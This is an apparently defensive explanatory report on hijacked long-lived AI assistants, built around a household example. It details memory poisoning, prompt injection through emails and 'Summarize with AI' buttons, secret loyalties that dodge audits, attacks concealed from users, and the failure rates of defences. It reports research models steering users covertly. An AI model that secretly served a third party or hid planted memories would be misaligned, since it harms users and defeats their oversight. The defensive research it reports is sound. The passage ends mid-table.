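# Compromised AI assistants that serve a third party: preventing, detecting and undoing a hijack of a long-lived assistant

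## What a long-lived assistant consists of, and what counts as compromise

A long-lived assistant is an AI assistant that keeps memory and standing access to a person's accounts across many sessions. Besides answering questions as an ordinary chatbot does, it can send email, fill in forms and keep working after the user has closed the app. Large companies brought such products to the general public in 2026. In September, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can book travel and negotiate for its user, as Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI's Dots, which can connect to more than 4,000 applications, came out the same month, and Google's Gemini Spark keeps running while the user's device is off, according to Shivam in *Chatbots to always-on AI*. People downloaded the Muse app more than ten million times in a little over a month,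 according to the Hindustan Times article *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. Security researchers often run their tests on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer.

An assistant is compromised when a change hidden from the user makes it serve a third party at the user's expense. Here, "beneficiary" means that third party; in research papers, the term is often "principal".

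Suppose a couple has used such an assistant for three years. It reads the family's mail, pays the bills from a joint account, and advises on insurance and on purchases from printers to a car. Its memory now holds several thousand notes, including the age of the boiler and the excess the couple prefer on their home policy. Neither has looked through the notes since the first month.

### The parts that persist

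Five parts of the assistant carry over from one session to the next, and different people can change each of them.

| Part | In the household | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained numbers that determine how the model responds | The provider or the model's developer; indirectly, anyone whose text ends up in the training data |
| Standing instructions | The provider's system prompt, plus the couple's rule that large payments need their approval | The provider; the user; in some designs the assistant itself |
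| Memory | Facts, preferences and records of past tasks | The assistant, after almost any task; the user; in some products a separate memory program |
| Add-ons | A connector to the bank and a tool that compares insurance quotes | The user who installs them; the author who writes and updates them; in some designs the assistant itself |
| Account permissions | The right to read the inbox and to pay from the joint account | The user, who grants and revokes them; the bank or mail service |

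Standing instructions are text that the provider or user sets once and the assistant reads in every session. An add-on is a skill, plug-in, connector or tool server that extends what the assistant can do. The big consumer products let the user control access to each application, and Google requires approval for certain sensitive actions in Spark, as Shivam notes in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*.

Three rows of the table describe the assistant itself. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's files into capability (skills), identity (persona, owner profile and operating rules) and knowledge (memory). OpenClaw loads these files at the start of a session and adapts to its owner by rewriting them as it learns. Unlike the other files, skills may contain program code, which runs directly on the owner's machine without the model inspecting it.

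That scheme does not cover weights or permissions. So a user who reads every file on the computer and finds nothing wrong has learned little about how the provider trained the model.

### One cycle of work

Suppose the home insurer emails a renewal offer. The assistant goes through four steps.

1. It retrieves. Along with its standing instructions, it pulls up the memories that bear on the task, such as the couple's preferred excess and last year's premium.
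2. It reads outside content: the email, the attached policy, perhaps some competing quotes on the web. Strangers wrote all of it.
3. It answers or acts. It may recommend a policy, or it may renew the old one and pay. Paying is a consequential action, meaning an act with effects outside the conversation; changing a setting and sending data are others.
4. It writes to memory. Depending on the design, the entry is a summary, a list of extracted facts, a record of steps that worked or the text itself, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes for an office email assistant.

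Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the cycle into two equations. Let M be the stored memory and let U = (q, d) be the input to a session, where q is the user's request and d is any document that comes with it. The writing step W updates the memory:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session with a new input U′, a retrieval step R picks out relevant memories and the model G produces the response y:

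y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The old document d does not appear in the second equation, but it can still affect y because M′ includes whatever W extracted from it. The equations are simplified in that they only add to memory, whereas real assistants also revise and delete entries.

W comes in two forms. In some products, the model selects what to save and calls a memory tool to save it. In others, a separate program, such as Mem0, processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Sometimes it does this only after the conversation has moved on, so a check during the conversation can't stop the save.

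Many of the defences against false memories depend on an origin label, which is added when an item is stored and records the channel it came from. Without this label, "prefers a low excess" looks the same in memory whether it came from the couple or from an insurer's brochure.

### Runs that nobody watches

A scheduler can start the cycle without the user, at set times, to have the assistant check the inbox or a pending task. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this background execution. Background execution uses the same memory and tools as a conversation, and the user hears about it only if the assistant finds something worth reporting.

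According to *Heartbeat migration* in OpenClaw's documentation, a standard installation sets up a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes, and a check with nothing to report can end without a message. That is up to 48 runs a day. At the same pace, the household's assistant would have run about 52,000 times in three years.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by largely the same group, describes how an email can influence the assistant days after it arrives. While running in the background, the assistant reads an email that seems to come from a colleague and recommends a particular version of some software. The user never reads the email. Days later, the user asks the assistant to install the software, and it picks that version because it has retained the recommendation. The paper attributes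 the problem to background runs sharing a session with ordinary conversation. The tests used a version of OpenClaw from January 2026, and OpenClaw has since replaced its mechanism for background runs. The new default check still uses the main conversation, though an owner can set up isolated checks instead.

Models tend to narrate what they are doing, but the chat window normally hides these intermediate steps, so users usually miss the chance to catch a bad memory as the assistant writes it. Reading the stored memory may mean opening files on a server or querying a database, and after months of use there is a lot to read.

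### Four ways to turn an assistant

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the assistant obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, and doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the narrower term "indirect prompt injection" when the text comes from outside material rather than from the user. This is the usual case for a household assistant.

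Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content stored in the assistant's memory, where it affects later sessions, whereas an injected instruction on its own normally stops working when the session ends. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that makes an assistant store a false record of which drink brand its user prefers. Prompt injection is a common way to poison memory, but the software example above used a plausible claim with no hidden command.

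A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a rare phrase. Attackers choose a rare trigger because people would notice the odd behaviour if the trigger turned up in everyday use.

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular beneficiary's interests. An attacker who plants a standard backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker who plants a secret loyalty instead sets a goal, and the model works out which acts would serve it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that loyalties can be broad or narrow both in how often they become active and in how much freedom the model has to choose what to do.

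Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small models with a narrow secret loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme actions in the politician's favour, but only if those users already showed extreme views that would help the politician. With everyone else, they behaved as normal assistants. An audit is a planned set of tests meant to reveal this kind of hidden behaviour in a model or assistant. These are research models, and they do not show that any product on sale has a secret loyalty.

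### What does not count

If the household's assistant recommends an insurer that turns out to be a poor choice, most of the possible explanations don't involve compromise.

The assistant may have made an honest error, with nobody trying to gain from it, by misreading the policy or relying on a review whose author was sincerely wrong. Such an error can be hard to tell from a compromise. In the software recommendation example, a mistaken colleague and an impostor could send the same email, and the assistant would store the same note. The two cases differ in the sender's purpose, which the note does not include.

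A disclosed advertisement is not compromise either. If the assistant marks the insurer as a paid placement, the couple can discount the advice. Microsoft (2026) describes undisclosed promotion. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable notes about themselves in assistants' memories, through web buttons that offered to summarise a page. Microsoft compares the practice to adware because the notes persist on the user's side without the user's clear awareness or informed consent. Not every attempt necessarily worked, since success varied by assistant and over time. Those that did work fit the definition of compromise, even though the companies were ordinary businesses and not criminal gangs.

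Flattery is a different harm from compromise. An assistant that praises the couple's plan to drop their flood cover is telling them what they want to hear, and it can do this without any insurer's influence. It would count as compromise if someone had tuned the assistant to flatter in order to sell.

A model can also have a bias that nobody intended. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged this and said it was an unintended result of the model having information about its own origins. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose, though users still had reason to object. The distinction matters to defenders mainly because it affects how they look for the problem. Someone who plants a loyalty can design it to pass the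 expected tests, whereas an accidental bias has not been deliberately hidden.

### When the provider sells the influence

Suppose the household's own provider takes money from an insurer and quietly tunes the assistant to favour that insurer's policies. This case is harder to classify. The provider is entitled to train the model and write its system prompt, so a search for unauthorised changes will find none. The nearest official term is NIST's "integrity violation", which means forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives, but it fits poorly because the provider sets those objectives. If the assistant favoured the insurer from the day the couple signed up, there is also no earlier, clean version to compare it with.

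Disclosure is also a matter of degree. A label beside each recommendation is clear enough, but a sentence about "commercial partners" deep in the terms of service is much less clear. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* includes corporations and AI company executives among the possible beneficiaries, so a provider's involvement does not rule out a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes loyalties that a developer conceals from those it states openly, for example in a published specification of how the model should behave. Regulators, customers and the press may be able to deal with the open ones.

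The most workable test is probably whether the user could reasonably know about the change, rather than who authorised it. By that test, hidden influence sold by the provider is compromise, with the insurer as beneficiary and the provider as a paid accomplice. Disclosure buried in the terms of service remains a borderline case. A household that worries about its provider cannot rely on the provider's own checks and needs some outside comparison.

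### One bad payment, or two years of slanted advice

A compromise can cost the household the same amount in very different ways. Suppose a forged invoice leads the assistant to pay $1,200 to a roofer who does not exist. The payment appears on the bank statement with a date and a recipient, and the couple know that nobody has worked on their roof. They can dispute the payment that week, and if the assistant keeps a log, they can find the email that caused it.

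Now suppose that a planted note has made the assistant favour one insurer and one chain of shops for two years. The couple spend $12,000 a year on things the assistant advises on, and the slant makes these 5% dearer on average, which adds $600 a year, or again $1,200 in total. This time there is no false transaction. The policies are genuine, the shopping was delivered, and the assistant could give a sensible reason for each recommendation. Security people would call this steering, which means pushing a user's beliefs or choices towards a goal the user has not been told about. It may show up only as drift, a gradual change in the assistant's behaviour measured against an earlier or independent baseline, and the couple have kept no baseline.

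The couple's loss may also be more than $1,200. If the favoured home policy has weaker flood cover, that costs them nothing until the cellar floods. Deleting the planted note may not end the slant, because by then the memory also holds two years of the couple's purchases from the favoured companies, which the assistant can read as evidence of what they like.

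## Listing who could redirect the assistant, and through which part

A defender first has to decide which attacks to prepare for, because forged invoices and slanted advice call for different precautions. Defenders usually do this with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. Zhang and colleagues begin their threat model for OpenClaw with assumptions about the victim, including that users do not routinely look at what the assistant has stored. They then describe the attack channel and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

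A household can write a few sentences about each attacker in the same order. For example, "An insurer's marketing agency wants us to renew with its client. It can put a button on a web page that one of us may click, but it cannot read our mail. We would probably not notice the attack, because we never open the assistant's memory."

The assumptions need as much care as the list of attackers, because each one excludes some attacks. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a set of tests for data theft through an assistant's memory, assumes an honest user and an attacker who can only send content, such as an email. Those assumptions suit its purpose, but a household that used them would leave out a thief with a password, an add-on's developer and everyone who works for the provider.

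### Seven routes

| Route | Access needed | Likely attacker | Users hit | How long it lasts | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside content | An email address, or a page the assistant will read | Fraudsters, marketers, pranksters | One recipient, or everyone whose assistant reads the page | Usually one session | The email or page, and a record of what the assistant did |
| Memory | A click, content the assistant saves from, or direct access to the store | Marketers, fraudsters | One per planted entry, though one link can plant many | Until someone deletes the entry, and its effects may outlast it | The entry, often without its source |
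| Add-ons | Control of the add-on's code or updates | A dishonest developer, a new owner, a hacker | Everyone who installed it | Until removal; memories it wrote remain | Code, version history, network traffic |
| Stolen account | A password or an unlocked device | Thieves, or someone close to the user | One household | Until the user shuts the intruder out; changed settings remain | Sign-in records, altered settings |
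| Provider's instructions | The right to edit the system prompt | The provider, perhaps for an advertiser | All users, or a chosen group | Until the next edit | The provider's edit history |
| Training data | Text that the developer will collect | Companies, propagandists | Everyone who uses the model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | A few documents among billions |
| Provider insider | Staff access to the weights, training or instructions | An employee with a cause or a paymaster | All users, or one chosen person | Possibly the life of the model | Internal access logs, which the insider may be able to alter |

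Many attacks pass through more than one row. Text from an email can end up as a memory, so the threat model should record both the email and the memory. Add-ons can start the same kind of chain. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an app installed in ChatGPT could write text into a context that other apps share, and how that text could then reach long-term memory. For the memory row, *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) suggests noting who writes the entry (often the assistant itself) and how the slanted content and the instruction to keep it each reach that writer.

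The trace left by a memory update depends a good deal on the product. Microsoft 365 Copilot records each update in the organisation's audit log, according to a June post on guarding AI memory (Microsoft, 2026). A couple with a consumer assistant may have only the memory entry itself to examine.

Published lists help to check that no row is missing. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a list of the top ten risks for AI agents that includes hijacked goals, memory poisoning and compromised suppliers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the identity abuse category as agents misusing or leaking credentials, which is close to the stolen-account row but not quite the same. A provider that sells influence fits only loosely under suppliers, so someone who copied the list could easily leave that row out.

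Some people who tamper with AI aren't trying to make it serve a third party. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. A household would notice this sabotage as bad service.

### What attackers want, and how likely they are to be caught

An attacker who steals data is paid once per victim, and the amount depends on what the inbox holds. A scanned passport is worth far more than boiler receipts. The owner still has the original, so nothing looks missing, but the attacker has to send the copy out, and the outgoing message or web request may show up in a log. *Trojan Hippo Bench* cites demonstrations of this kind of theft against ChatGPT and Gemini.

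A single harmful action, like the payment to the nonexistent roofer, gets the attacker cash immediately, but no more than the assistant will pay without asking. The victim will probably find out within weeks, so this aim suits someone who needs to succeed only once and can then disappear.

Steering an assistant earns little per decision, but the income continues. If an insurer pays an agency $100 for each policy sold, steering one household earns the agency $100 a year, and steering ten thousand earns it $1 million. Checks on individual steps can miss this pattern. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks in which slow-drift attacks could escape evaluations that looked at one step at a time.

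Steering does carry one risk that fraud does not. A planted note has to name the company it favours, and that company has an address and a reputation. The note is not proof of who planted it, however. An over-keen agency could have done it without telling its client. Rivals are another possibility, since marketers already worry about competitors seeding the web with damaging material about them, according to Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*

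An attacker can also combine these aims. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reported that the security company Forcepoint got a test assistant to remember a fake travel provider and recommend it later. An attacker could use this method to steer users to the fake provider and then rob them.

On the public web, attempts to steer AI systems greatly outnumber attempts to steal secrets. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-connected machines for text aimed at AI systems, and confirmed 15,387 injected prompts. Of these, 1,521 tried to promote a product, source or person, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. The largest group tried to make the AI produce rubbish, and thousands more were defensive, such as orders not to reuse a page's content. Few of the prompts would have worked. In tests on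 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text.

Google found much the same when it scanned an archive of the public web. Data theft was rare and crude, and many of the prompts seemed to be experiments or pranks. But the number of malicious prompts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects more attacks because assistants are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

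Neither scan covered private email. A thief who wants copies of one family's passports has no reason to publish the attack on a website, so the rarity of theft in these figures is only weak evidence that a household whose assistant reads every message is safe.

### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

The clearest evidence of attempts to steer assistants through their memory comes from the February 2026 study by Microsoft's security researchers, who call the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. A web page offers a summary through a button that links to an assistant's website with a request already filled in, which most major assistants support. When the user clicks, the assistant opens in the user's own session and runs the request. The request is for the summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. The user gets the summary, and the assistant may save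 that instruction as a preference that it will retrieve in later conversations.

In the equations for one cycle of work, this injected instruction arrives in q, the user's request, rather than in d, the document, where such instructions ordinarily arrive. An assistant that has learned to ignore orders inside documents may therefore still obey it. An origin label would also name the user as the source, unless the product marks pre-filled requests separately. Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictitious productivity site. The resulting memory, reproduced in The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, was dated and described the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

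The researchers counted the 31 companies from AI-related links they saw in 60 days of email traffic. Those links held over 50 distinct prompts (50 in another passage of the same report). The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were meant to store entire passages of advertising copy.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether anyone bought anything as a result. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. A review of email traffic would miss buttons that readers came across only on websites, so 31 is best read as the minimum number of companies that tried this.

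Some accounts also got the number wrong. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, a summary marked as AI-generated, refers to over 50 companies, but that figure appears to be the number of prompts.

*Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) had presented the method to marketers the previous June under the name CiteMET. Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools, including a software package also called CiteMET. A company could therefore use the method by adding a plug-in to its website, without an attacker's skills.

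Later reports add cases but no comparable count. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes two vendors that were still using such buttons, one selling software for managing user consent and the other selling web security. The security vendor's buttons invited readers of its competitor comparisons to ask an AI for a second opinion. Reflectiz sells a service that detects these links, so it benefits if the problem seems large. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* says hundreds of bloggers have experimented with AI buttons, though not all such buttons ask the assistant to remember anything. Microsoft's June post on memory has no new figure either.

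Search Engine Land also defends the buttons. It condemns hidden instructions, but argues that a visible, pre-filled request is closer to a bookmark, since the user can read, edit or ignore it, and the saved memory affects only that user. This is persuasive for a button labelled "Remember this site", but much less so for one labelled "Summarize", particularly if the request runs immediately, without confirmation, as Reflectiz found. The button's label matters more than the text in the link when judging whether the user could reasonably know what the button does.

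In May 2026, Google extended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, Gizmodo reported. The rule applies to answers in Google Search and doesn't cover a note in someone's personal assistant.

### One victim or a million

An attack on one household leaves evidence only in that household. The evidence may be a single email, worded for the couple, and a single odd entry in the assistant's memory, and nobody else has a copy to compare. The couple can test their assistant by putting the same question to a new account with no memory or add-ons. If the advice changes, the cause is something particular to their own assistant, which may be a planted note or just their real preferences.

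That test fails when someone has slanted the model for everybody. The assistant then gives the same advice on the new account as on the old one, so the comparison falsely reassures whoever runs it.

A mass attack can be detected in the totals across users. Suppose an assistant recommends a home insurer to each of a million users once a year, and one insurer normally gets 10% of the recommendations. Chance alone would typically move that share by about 0.03 percentage points (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000,000)). An attacker who tilts the model enough to raise the share to 11% gains 10,000 recommendations a year, but the increase is more than thirty times the usual variation. One household, with one recommendation a year, could not tell 10% from 11% in a lifetime. The provider could detect the change, although it would still have to rule out innocent causes such as a price cut. If the provider is selling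 the influence, outsiders would have to collect their own sample by asking the same question from many accounts.

The buttons fall in between, because each click changes one person's memory, but the same wording recurs in thousands of links and defenders can search for it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the prompts in their collection. Their search started from known phrases, so it favoured repetitive attacks and would probably have missed a message written for one family.

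Some attacks reach many people without changing anyone's assistant. A single planted comment can alter what AI recommends, according to a Cornell Tech paper described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers*. The comment is public evidence of the attack, and the website can delete it.

### Ranking the household's risks

The table below applies the seven routes to the couple's assistant, with the most pressing first. The order reflects how likely each attack is, how much harm it would do, and how long it could go on before the couple noticed. It is a judgement, because the studies above count attempts rather than households harmed.

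| Rank | Route | Attacker and access | Who else it hits | How long it lasts | What the couple could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory | An insurer's agency, through one click on a summary button | Others who click | Years | One note among several thousand |
| 2 | Outside content | A fraudster who emails a forged invoice | Perhaps nobody | One payment | The email and the bank statement |
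| 3 | Stolen account | A thief with a reused password | Nobody | Days or weeks | A sign-in alert, unfamiliar payments |
| 4 | Add-ons | A new owner of the quote-comparison tool, who hides cheaper insurers | All the tool's users | Until they remove it | Better quotes when they search by hand |
| 5 | Provider's instructions | The provider, paid by an insurer | All its users | Until the deal ends | Perhaps a line in the terms of service |
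| 6 | Provider insider | An employee who tilts the model | All its users | Months or years | Almost nothing |
| 7 | Training data | A company that floods the web with praise for itself | Everyone who uses the model | Until the next model, or longer | Almost nothing |

Memory comes first because attacking it takes little effort, ordinary companies already try to do it, and the couple are unlikely to notice, since they no longer look through the notes.

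The forged invoice is probably just as likely, but it would show up on the bank statement, and their rule on large payments limits the loss. Ranking outside content second is reasonable if the bank or the payment software enforces that rule. If the rule is only a sentence in the standing instructions, a well-written email might get the assistant to ignore it, and outside content would then rank first.

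A stolen account would do more damage than either of the first two, since the thief could approve payments as one of the couple and rewrite the rules. It ranks third assuming the couple use two-step sign-in. If they don't, it should rank first, and it is also the easiest to fix. The comparison tool comes next because it shapes every insurance decision. The bank connector could do more harm, but it ranks lower because the bank that provides it has strong reasons to look after it.

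The last three rows rank low partly because the couple can do little about them. Selling influence ranks above the other two because the provider already has the access and a commercial motive. An insider would risk dismissal and possibly prosecution, and someone who seeds training data has little control over what the model learns from it.

A provider with a million such households would face the same risks in different proportions. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of households have a planted note costing $600 a year, and that the chance of an insider slanting the model in a given year is 1 in 10,000. Planted notes would cost users $30 million a year. The insider would cost them an average of only $60,000 a year, which keeps that row near the bottom. But in the year it happened, users would lose $600 million, and only the provider could have prevented it.

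## How one outside message becomes a lasting false memory

The planted note, first in the household's ranking of risks, has further to go than a forged invoice. Suppose an insurer's agency emails the couple a newsletter, and some of its text is meant to leave a false record that they prefer that insurer. The agency gains nothing unless four things happen:

1. The assistant stores the record while it reads the newsletter.
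2. The couple don't notice. If the assistant tells them about a new memory concerning insurers, they can delete it.
3. Months later, when the policy comes up for renewal, the assistant retrieves the record from among several thousand others.
4. The record changes what the assistant recommends or does.

The chance that the whole attack works is the product of four chances, each counted only among the cases that got through the earlier stages:

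P(success) = P(stored) × P(unnoticed | stored) × P(retrieved | stored, unnoticed) × P(acted on | stored, unnoticed, retrieved)

If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, the attack as a whole succeeds 41% of the time.

Each stage depends on a different part of the assistant: the first on the writing step (W in the earlier notation for one cycle of work), the second on what the assistant shows its user, the third on the retrieval step (R), and the fourth on the model (G). The overall rate alone isn't enough to tell which part to repair, and someone who has tested only one stage can be badly wrong about the rest.

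Earlier research skipped some of the stages. AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could write directly to the memory store, and MINJA (2025) assumed the attacker could chat with the assistant. The 2026 studies below assume a stranger who can only put text where the assistant will read it.

### Storage

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. The documents included news articles, emails, court rulings and program code. The false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances in 500 pairs, and about how the assistant should carry out tasks in the other 200. The researchers reused their main attack text across pairs, changing only the memory to be planted. They gave the assistant the document with an ordinary question about it, then checked whether the assistant had saved a memory with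 the attacker's meaning.

When the assistants saved memories themselves, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and personal details, Kimi-K2.6 stored 95.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For the memories about tasks, the rates were 91.5%, 81.0% and 6.5%. When a separate program did the saving, GPT-5.5's rate for preferences fell to 75.0% and Sonnet's to 13.6%. That program received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so it could store a false detail only if the answer included it. The tests with the separate program also used a different attack text, so the setup alone may not explain the drop.

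The difference between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet depends heavily on the setup each model runs in. The researchers also ran each model under the other companies' setups, swapping the system prompt, the memory tool and the way the assistant presents a document to the model. GPT-5.5 stored 97% of the false memories under its own company's style of setup, 3% under the Claude style and 1% under the Gemini style. Sonnet stored 36% under the Claude style and 77% under the GPT style. The researchers reconstructed some of these setups from leaked prompts, so the exact figures may not match the real products. Still, the gaps are large enough to show that a provider could remove much of the risk without retraining its model, and that a buyer learns little about that risk from the model's name alone.

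The main attack text asked for a memory more or less openly. Assistants also save things that nobody has asked them to save. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which outside content reaches long-term memory:

- The content includes an instruction to save something, and the assistant follows it.
- The assistant's standing instructions tell it to keep whatever seems important, and it judges that the content qualifies.
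- A session grows too long or ends, and the assistant condenses it into a summary that mixes the user's words with a stranger's.
- The assistant finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

Only the first of these requires text that looks like a command, so a filter that searches for commands will miss attacks through the other three. A false procedure is probably the worst kind of false memory, because the assistant carries it out step by step, whereas it may weigh a false fact against other facts. Dash and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source assistant, succeeded about half the time on average. The assistant that read and wrote memory more readily was easier to attack.

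Pulipaka and colleagues also tested defences at this stage. A short warning in the system prompt against saving memories just because a document says to reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's storage rate to zero but left GPT-5.5's at 94.6% for preferences and personal details. A longer warning, which the researchers had refined automatically against examples of the attack, reduced every model's rate to about 6% or less. But when they revised the attack with that defence in place, the rate rose to 64.6% for Kimi-K2.6 and 25.2% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Marking the document as untrusted material kept Kimi's rate below 5% even against a revised attack, but DeepSeek's was still 67.4%. With the warnings, the models still saved almost everything that users directly asked them to remember.

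A separate model that scans each document before the assistant reads it worked better than the warnings. The best scanner flagged nearly all the poisoned documents, located the planted passage in about 96% of them and raised no false alarms. The test used 20 known styles of attack and did not let the attacker adapt to the scanner. Given what happened to the warnings, the scanner would probably locate fewer planted passages if the attacker knew about it.

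### Concealment

A false memory that the user spots straight away is little more than a nuisance, so Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it was also concealed from the user. Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases covering health and safety, money, the accuracy of information, computer security and disruption to everyday tasks. Each case has an inbox on a real mail server with several harmless emails and one from the attacker. After the assistant has processed the inbox, the tester opens a new session and asks a natural question to which the false memory is relevant.

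MemGhost, the researchers' automated attack, can send only one email and gets no feedback. The attacker doesn't know which model the victim uses or what is already in the assistant's memory. The researchers used 52 cases to develop the attack and the other 56 to test it. They ran each case both in the background, where the assistant checks the mail on its own schedule, and in the foreground, where a user asks for an inbox summary.

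| Model | Run | Stored | Nothing revealed to the user | Changed later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenClaw) | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenClaw) | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code SDK) | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code SDK) | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
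| MiniMax-M2.5 | Background | 94.6% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Foreground | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

Every column is a share of all 56 cases, so multiplying the first three does not give the last. The headline rates of 87.5% and 71.4%, both from background runs, represent 49 and 40 cases. Sonnet ran in an assistant that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit, because Anthropic restricts the use of its subscriptions in other companies' agents.

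MiniMax-M2.5 shows most clearly why concealment should be measured separately. In the foreground it stored almost every false memory, but it also tends to include its private reasoning in its replies, which revealed most of the attacks. The researchers suggest that as assistants stop narrating their work, users will find this kind of attack harder to spot.

These tests had no human participants, and a language model judged whether the visible reply revealed the attack. A busy person might skim past a line that the judge counted as a disclosure, so the concealment figures may be too low.

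Models also differ in what they do after resisting an attack. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 42% of the cases where it saved no memory about preferences or personal details, often explaining to the user that the document contained a suspicious request. GPT-5.4 did so in 3% of such cases and otherwise answered the question without comment. The open refusal is more useful to the couple because they learn of the attempt and can block the sender or look for earlier attempts that worked.

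Zhang and colleagues tried three existing defences against MemGhost, each at a different point:

- DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 92% of the attack emails.
- Meta-SecAlign, a model that its developers trained to ignore instructions in outside content, stored the false memory in 49% of cases. Its replies almost never revealed anything.
- AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of what an assistant did, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the assistant using Claude Code.

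A much simpler measure worked better in one respect. The researchers added a sentence to the user's request asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, but its reply revealed the attack in nearly all of them, and the attack's overall success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. With Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 48.2% to 23.2%. The measure is free for a household to try, but it only helps if someone reads the report and deletes the memory. The researchers also tested it only in the foreground, whereas the couple's assistant does most of its work when nobody has asked it anything.

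The two studies also differ on Sonnet 4.6, which stored 6.5% of the task memories in one and, when running in the background, 73% of a mixed set of false facts and preferences in the other. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacks, cases and setups all differed. Zhang and colleagues used five simple hand-written attacks for comparison. None got Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 to store anything, so a tester who tried only those would have passed both models.

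### Retrieval

A stored memory has no effect until the assistant retrieves it, which depends heavily on how close the later request is to the memory's subject. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with a separate model that reads the stored memories and picks out the relevant ones. The model picked out the false preference or personal detail 90–95% of the time when the request was on a related subject, and 3–8% of the time when it was about something else. The assistant would therefore usually retrieve a planted note about insurers when the couple's insurance came up for renewal, but rarely when they discussed the boiler.

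Many products use a cheaper method. They convert the request and each memory into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then return a fixed number of the closest matches, however poor. When this method returned 15 memories from a store of 40 to 60, it brought up false preferences for 34–44% of unrelated requests. Returning only five reduced that to 3–6%. False memories about how to carry out tasks came up for at least 98% of unrelated requests in both cases, apparently because they resemble almost any request to do something.

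The design of the memory system matters at least as much once an assistant has worked through a long run of tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests five open-source memory systems on the same 155 sequences of sessions, each with 3 to 60 tasks, covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Poisoned text appears once, normally in something the assistant reads during the first task. After that the attacker does nothing, and the assistant carries on with ordinary work, saving and retrieving memories. The paper checks for a specific harmful result, such as a $10 transfer to the attacker's account or a recommendation of a particular hotel.

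The next table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, with attacks that the researchers adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Stored (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later tasks) | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
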